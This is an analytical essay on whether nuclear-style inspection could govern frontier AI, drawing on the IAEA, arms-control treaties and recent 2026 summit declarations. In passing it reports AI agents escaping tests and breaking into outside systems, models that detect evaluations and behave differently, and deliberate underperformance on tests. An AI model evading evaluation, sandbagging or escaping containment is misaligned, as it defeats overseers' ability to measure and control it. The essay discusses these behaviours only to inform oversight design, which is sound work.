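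Researchers have taken up the proposal more readily than governments. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using AI to look for signs of engineering in genetic data. Fluegel suggests scanning published information for hints of secret programmes, and using the president's interest to win American support for the convention in general. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for a UN committee, sees a chance to modernise the convention if governments do so in a way that builds confidence and cooperation. According to the Georgetown article, AI should support human judgement and never decide whether a country is complying.

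These ideas are sensible, but they would mostly produce clues. Suppose software monitors 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are secretly working on weapons. If it flags nine of those ten and 2% of the rest, it will flag about 200 innocent laboratories. The IAEA can send inspectors to resolve such doubts, at least in countries with an Additional Protocol. The convention has no inspectors, and a government accused on the basis of American software would have good reason to dispute the result. AI therefore cannot replace a biological inspectorate, though it might make one more efficient.

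The American government does not appear to have published a design since the December event. According to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* (2026), Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would not join global regulation of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". He could still offer American software to the convention's members, but other governments would want a say in how it worked, and he has ruled out international rules for AI.

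### What the nuclear inspectors had

Three differences help to explain why governments gave nuclear inspectors wider rights in the 1990s and refused to create biological ones.

Nuclear inspectors could account for uranium, which has to be mined and pass through large plants, whereas a biological weapons programme can begin with a vial of bacteria. AI lies somewhere between the two. An inspector could find and count the chips in a large data centre, but chips, like fermenters, have many uses, and anyone with a finished model can copy it, much as a scientist can regrow a culture.

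The IAEA also had an inspectorate in place when Iraq's programme came to light, and its staff drafted the reforms. The Biological Weapons Convention had no staff in 1991, so everything had to be written by diplomats, who change posts every few years. In February 2026 Guthrie thought that perhaps only a handful of the delegates discussing scientific advice had taken part in the preparations for the 2022 conference. AI has no international inspectorate. National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models, but they have no right to enter another country's laboratories.

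Finally, the leading nuclear powers agreed on stopping other countries from getting the bomb, and the nuclear rules left their own arsenals alone. The biological convention binds all its members equally, so the protocol would have sent inspectors to American drug companies and military laboratories. The powers still strongly distrust one another. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department's 2025 compliance report accused China's military of using AI in biological research with possible military uses, and raised concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

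Agreement between governments probably mattered more than already having inspectors. Chemical plants, like biological facilities, have many legitimate uses, yet governments created the chemical weapons inspectorate from nothing in the 1990s, once the United States and Russia had both decided to destroy their stocks. This is discouraging for AI, because a worthwhile inspection treaty would have to cover the leading American companies, and the United States refused the biological protocol partly to protect its companies' secrets.

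### What national controls can replace

Defenders of the biological regime reply that biology is still governed despite the failure in Geneva. The convention requires its members to pass their own laws against biological weapons, and in 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to keep them from terrorists. The United States has rules on listed pathogens, risky research and DNA orders. India has proposed a model framework for other countries that includes oversight of dual-use research and domestic reporting. Guthrie also thinks the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared.

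They have a point, although nobody can be sure how many governments have such weapons without inspections. The larger difficulty is that national laws can stop a careless scientist or a terrorist, but Biopreparat belonged to the government that would have enforced them. Domestic rules also work less well in isolation. RAND (2026), announcing a report on nine safeguards against biological attacks that use AI, warns that several of them lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

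National rules could do more for AI, because private companies build most of the advanced models and a government can regulate companies on its territory without a treaty. Those rules might well stop a firm from releasing a dangerous model. But China and the United States would still have to rely on spies and the occasional defector to learn what models the other's military was training.

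## Borrowing inspection tools for an international AI agency

Inspectors can learn things that spies and defectors miss. Since 2023, politicians, company heads and researchers have proposed an international agency that would send inspectors to AI developers, which would be the most direct way to apply existing inspection tools to AI. No such agency exists yet, so the evidence is limited to the proposals, a few studies of which methods might work, and what governments have done so far.

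### From OpenAI's proposal to the Bridgetown summit

Six days after his Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the idea in more detail on OpenAI's website. They thought the world would probably need something like the IAEA for projects aiming at superintelligence. Once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect its systems, demand audits and restrict the release of its models. They added that tracking computing power and energy use would help.

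António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea a few weeks later. But in August 2025 UN members created only a panel of scientists to assess the evidence and a regular conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can carry out inspections.

The proposal returned in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside systems. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring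 governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The appeal does not mention the IAEA, but Støre made the comparison, according to Anews, a Turkish news channel. Stubb told Politico that he would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left the form open to avoid putting off people who have doubts about the UN. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

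Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, and to hold developers liable (reported in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). The nuclear and health regimes did take years to negotiate. But an international inspectorate might help one government learn what another's military was building, which domestic prosecutions would not.

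In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a narrower body that would set standards for containing models that are good at hacking and keep a register of serious security incidents. According to Report, they also want developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" at first, meaning on computers not connected to outside networks. The register would resemble WHO's reporting system more than the IAEA's accounts, because it would depend on someone admitting an incident.

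Governments have so far preferred commitments that need no agency. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held a video meeting with about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads and issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed first. The signatories intend to develop a shared way of assessing risks, publish non-sensitive test results and improve the exchange of warnings, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries was among the first signatories.

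OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed and promised mechanisms for shutting models down. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That seems fair, because the French announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is true but commits them to nothing.

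Macron told a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the call by 23 November. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If large economies required this, the call would have some force without a treaty. At the same summit, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to develop it. The UN General Assembly will discuss AI informally on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027 (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and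 accountability?*).

None of these commitments gives an international inspector the right to enter a company's premises. Grossi, the head of the nuclear agency, has doubts about global control of AI. He spoke out against it in a July 2026 interview with RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, according to RIA Novosti's headline. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper, interpreted the same interview as doubt that such control is possible. The second reading is less damaging to the proposal, since control that is impractical today may become practical later.

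### Copying an agency or choosing from its tools

Most scholars who find the nuclear precedent useful do not want a second IAEA. Governments that copied the whole agency would also copy its dependence on the Security Council and its lenient treatment of the recognised nuclear powers, which they could avoid by adopting only selected tools, such as its inventories. Hatz reports that many researchers reject copying any single institution and would combine functions from several, such as the IAEA's inspections, the climate panel's scientific assessments and the international standards for civil aviation. They expect AI to be governed by what political scientists call a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge.

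This distinction lets the defenders avoid objections to the nuclear agency as a whole, but the tools are hard to borrow separately because they depend on one another. Nuclear inspectors visit sites to compare what they see with what the state declared, so declarations and visits are each less useful alone. Declarations without visits have worked poorly under the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone selecting tools for AI therefore has to ask which others each tool needs.

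Hatz's review shows that much of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology has nothing to do with inspections. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that used a nuclear case to draw conclusions about governing AI, and found 43. The nuclear cases range from the invention of the bomb to the safety rules for power stations. Her main finding is that writers use the comparison in ways that do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology.

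Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt a theory from nuclear strategy, mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. They argue that each great power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, which would deter all of them from trying. This requires rivals to be able to damage each other's projects, but it doesn't require AI to resemble a warhead. Ord (2022) instead looks for mistakes to avoid. He points out that Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, despite its heavy security. He concludes that an AI company should not postpone its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because its ideas would leak and its lead would be short.

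Old proposals can also make new ones seem less outlandish. In 1946, an American government report recommended that an international authority own and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan was never adopted, but Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the idea for new technologies such as AI.

Hatz's finding is persuasive as a description, but the way she selected works favoured it. She included only works that used a nuclear case to draw lessons for AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a case closely or made no recommendations. Most people who think the comparison worthless would not have written such a work. Her finding also helps defenders of inspections less than it seems to. Ord's warning may stop a company from making a mistake, but inspectors can't learn from it how to check anything.

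### Krawec's 24 tools

Krawec lists the 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a country, grouped by whether the information comes from the country itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as the press and foreign governments. For each tool, she looks for one counterpart in the development of AI models and another in compute. She then asks how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools in detail and rates their overall feasibility as high, medium and low.

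The tool with the high rating is a database, the IAEA's Open Source Information System. Twice a day it collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts from the web that may bear on a country's nuclear work. Software labels each item with the country concerned and a score for its likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipping records. Krawec rates it highly because researchers could build it with modest funding and would not need permission from any government or company.

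Krawec gives voluntary reporting the medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA more than the rules require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. AI companies already do something similar when they publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, its risks and how the company tested it. Krawec would like companies to also report known cases of misuse, the detailed results of tests in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, and their participation in outside audits. She rates voluntary reporting only medium because each company can decide to stop, though she thinks the threat of legislation might keep them reporting.

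Krawec gives the inventory her low rating. A nuclear plant must send the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material, including the type, quantity, form and location. An AI company or the owner of its data centre could submit a "hardware inventory report" listing its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would be confidential, as nuclear declarations are. The rating is low because no agency has the power to demand these lists. Counting the hardware would not be difficult, since companies presumably keep such lists for their own accounts.

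The low rating is therefore not evidence that inspections of AI would fail for technical reasons. The inventory doesn't show that an agency is within reach, however, because it would come after the agency. National governments could start instead. The United States and China could each require the inventories by law from companies on their territory, and later agree to exchange them. That would take two governments rather than a new world body, though they are the two hardest to persuade.

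Krawec rates how feasible each tool is. In these three examples, the tools that are easier to introduce would reveal less about a company with something to hide. A database of published material would miss anything unpublished, and a voluntary report would include only what the company is willing to admit. The commitments in the Paris Call are mostly voluntary. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and others might disagree with some of them.

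Krawec's best argument is that the IAEA compares sources, so a weak source can still expose a false statement in another. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at a site. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs 140 megawatts. If the electricity company's public filings show the site drawing a steady 210 megawatts, the company may have 50,000 undeclared chips there. Krawec suggests that researchers study satellite heat images for the same purpose. Someone would still have to inspect the site, and at present nobody could require an inspection.

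### Chips in place of uranium

Most plans for an AI agency depend on the tool that Krawec considers least feasible. An inspectorate needs something physical and scarce that developers cannot do without, and advanced chips come closest. Hatz discusses two works that developed this comparison, a study of nuclear arms control by Baker (2023) and a paper by Sastry and colleagues (2024).

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have more control over chips than over data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and a handful of companies dominate their production. They borrow the idea of controlling a necessary ingredient without claiming that chips behave like uranium. They accept that hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they give off no radiation, and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear equivalent and could undermine hardware controls.

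Baker studied how governments checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that if governments prepared in time, they could make rules on large-scale AI development about as easy to check as some nuclear agreements that had worked. This preparation would be demanding, because they would need ways to examine what chips are doing without exposing companies' secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, so that they could extend it quickly once they agreed on the danger.

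Later work has moved further from the uranium comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Krawec cites, describes six largely independent ways of checking large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors who used all six would check what the machines do as well as how many there are. But some of these devices have not yet been built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

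Besides the smuggling and better algorithms that AI Frontiers describes, another development has weakened the case for focusing on chips. Developers have found that they can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. A limit on the computing power used in training would miss that improvement.

In some respects, chips are more like missiles than uranium. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, every long-range missile had its own identification number, and each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The treaty shows that the two most powerful countries can accept inspections of their own weapons, which the IAEA's example does not. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

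### A chip inventory worked through

Suppose a company declares 100,000 AI chips in a data centre at the start of the year. It receives 20,000 more and removes 5,000, so it should have 115,000 at the end. An inspector counts 114,200. The sum is the one that nuclear inspectors use:

100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 − 114,200 = 800 chips unaccounted for

In a plutonium plant, the inspectors would ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. Bookkeeping works better for chips than for plutonium because chips are separate items with serial numbers, so the inspector can list the 800 missing chips individually. Technicians may have sent some for repair without recording it, or a lorry may have taken a few racks to another of the company's sites. The inspector can look for the serial numbers in the records of the manufacturer and other data centres. The company might try to hide a loss by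 borrowing chips from another site, but inspectors could count both sites on the same day.

The first difficulty is that the inspector does not know what the 114,200 chips that are present have computed. Chips carry no physical traces of their past use, unlike nuclear material, whose isotopes show how far uranium has been enriched or roughly how long fuel spent in a reactor. The company's own staff might not know either, because it may have rented the chips to a customer in another country.

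The inventory would not show whether someone had copied a model either, because copying leaves the number of chips unchanged, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the plant. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and could be copied over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes.

It is also not known how many missing chips should cause alarm. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kilograms. A possible starting point for chips is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training, the 800 missing chips would reach that threshold in about a year. The full 115,000 would take two and a half days.

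By that measure the missing chips seem a minor worry, but they could become a larger one over time. Chips wear out more slowly than a reactor uses up fuel, so whoever has the 800 can wait while better algorithms make them more useful. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been cutting the computing power language models need for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for two years, the 800 chips could do what 7,200 can do today, and the year's work would take about six weeks. An agency that set a similar threshold for chips would have to keep lowering it, while the IAEA has kept its 8 kilograms for decades.

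### Measuring what a model can do

Even perfect accounts would leave out what a finished model can do, which is what worries governments most. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, bases his criticism of an "IAEA for AI" on this gap. He compares six ways of governing powerful technology, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary promises of AI companies, and judges each by six standards from political theory. The IAEA scores well on accountability because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. It scores less well on correcting violators because a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

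Rost argues that AI has no equivalent of the measurements nuclear inspectors rely on. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. Some models can also detect tests, with up to 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and behave differently during them. He adds that a nuclear inspector does not have to be as clever as the physicists she inspects, whereas someone who tests an advanced AI system may have to match it. Governments that ignored these differences would be copying "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation", with a headquarters and inspectors but without the measurements that made people trust the inspectors.

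Rost admits that the ratings are his alone and that other analysts might disagree. The argument about measurement, which is the most serious one against transfer, does not depend on these ratings, but there are several replies to it.

Governments could agree on limits that inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in one place or the computing power used to train a model, and leave what a model can do out of the treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked in a similar way. But the link between computing power and danger keeps changing, so a company could obey the limit and still build something dangerous.

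Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden programme either. Even the IAEA's "broader conclusion" means only that inspectors with wide access found no sign of one. Rost therefore slightly overstates the contrast between nuclear and AI inspections, though finding nothing is still stronger evidence in nuclear work, because secret plants tend to leave traces.

Rost's claim that testers must match the system they test is only partly right. A tester who could not have written a piece of hacking software can still check whether it broke into the target computer. This works for abilities that a model displays, but not if the model deliberately does badly on the test.

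The most promising reply is that an agency could check how companies behave and leave others to assess what their models can do. For example, the scientists demand air-gapped systems, and an inspector can see whether a computer has a network connection and could seal an unused port, as nuclear inspectors seal containers. She could also check whether a company had run the tests it promised and reported its incidents on time. An employee could still carry a model out on a disk, and companies connect their models to the internet when they sell access to them. Rost's criticism is therefore very strong against an agency that certified models as safe, but much weaker against one that checked whether developers followed agreed precautions.

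### What happens after a breach

An agency with well-chosen tools could still achieve little if nobody acted on its findings. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws on a comparison by Wasil and his colleagues of five security agreements: the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. They looked at each one's purpose and powers, who makes its decisions, and what happened when a member broke the rules.

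The chemical weapons inspectorate is the most instructive of the five for AI, because it has the stronger formal powers. One member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another with as little as 12 hours' notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. In 2021 the inspectorate's members suspended some of Syria's rights after finding that it had broken the rules, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil notes that the inspectorate had opened no official investigation. He concludes that enforcement depends on the major powers, which can leave an agreement or block action under it.

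An AI agency would depend from the start on two of those powers, the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading models. Neither government signed the September appeal, and Trump has ruled out joining global regulation. Macron's proposal to make market access conditional might reach American companies without their government's consent, because they want customers in Europe, but it would not affect a secret government project.

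Wasil still thinks an agreement could be worthwhile, because it would not have to last forever. He discusses a plan to confine the most advanced AI research to one secure international laboratory, with inspectors looking for forbidden projects elsewhere. The aim would be to gain enough time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, whether that took 10 years or 50. Inspections have a lower standard to meet if the agreement is temporary. The 2015 Iran deal gives his view some support, since it gained a few years. The argument is weaker if AI progress is so fast that a single undetected project could overtake the international one within months.

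### Promotion and control

The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, medicine and farming in return for accepting inspectors. In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) examine what those who want to govern AI can learn from this double task of promoting and controlling a technology. According to Hatz, they think it would be wrong to copy any one institution directly.

An agency that both inspects AI and helps spread its benefits would suit the politics of AI. The leaders who signed the September appeal do not want oversight to make access to those benefits more unequal between countries. Poorer countries with no advanced AI industry have little reason to join an agency that only inspects. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, proposes that member countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and limit the chips that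 non-members can get.

Two studies that Law and Ho cite, by Fuhrmann (2009) and by Brown and Kaplow (2014), found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Promoting a technology can also compromise its regulator. The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry.

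An AI agency might avoid some of these problems by keeping a model on its own computers and letting countries use it over the internet. It could then cut off a country that broke the rules, whereas the IAEA cannot take back what a country's engineers have learned. But a country that relies on access from abroad can lose it through no fault of its own. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update reports.

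The IAEA has dealt with a similar fear among countries that buy reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if its usual supplier fails to deliver. An AI agency could keep a reserve of computing power for the same reason, but it would need a government willing to host the machines, and it would probably have to buy the chips from American companies.
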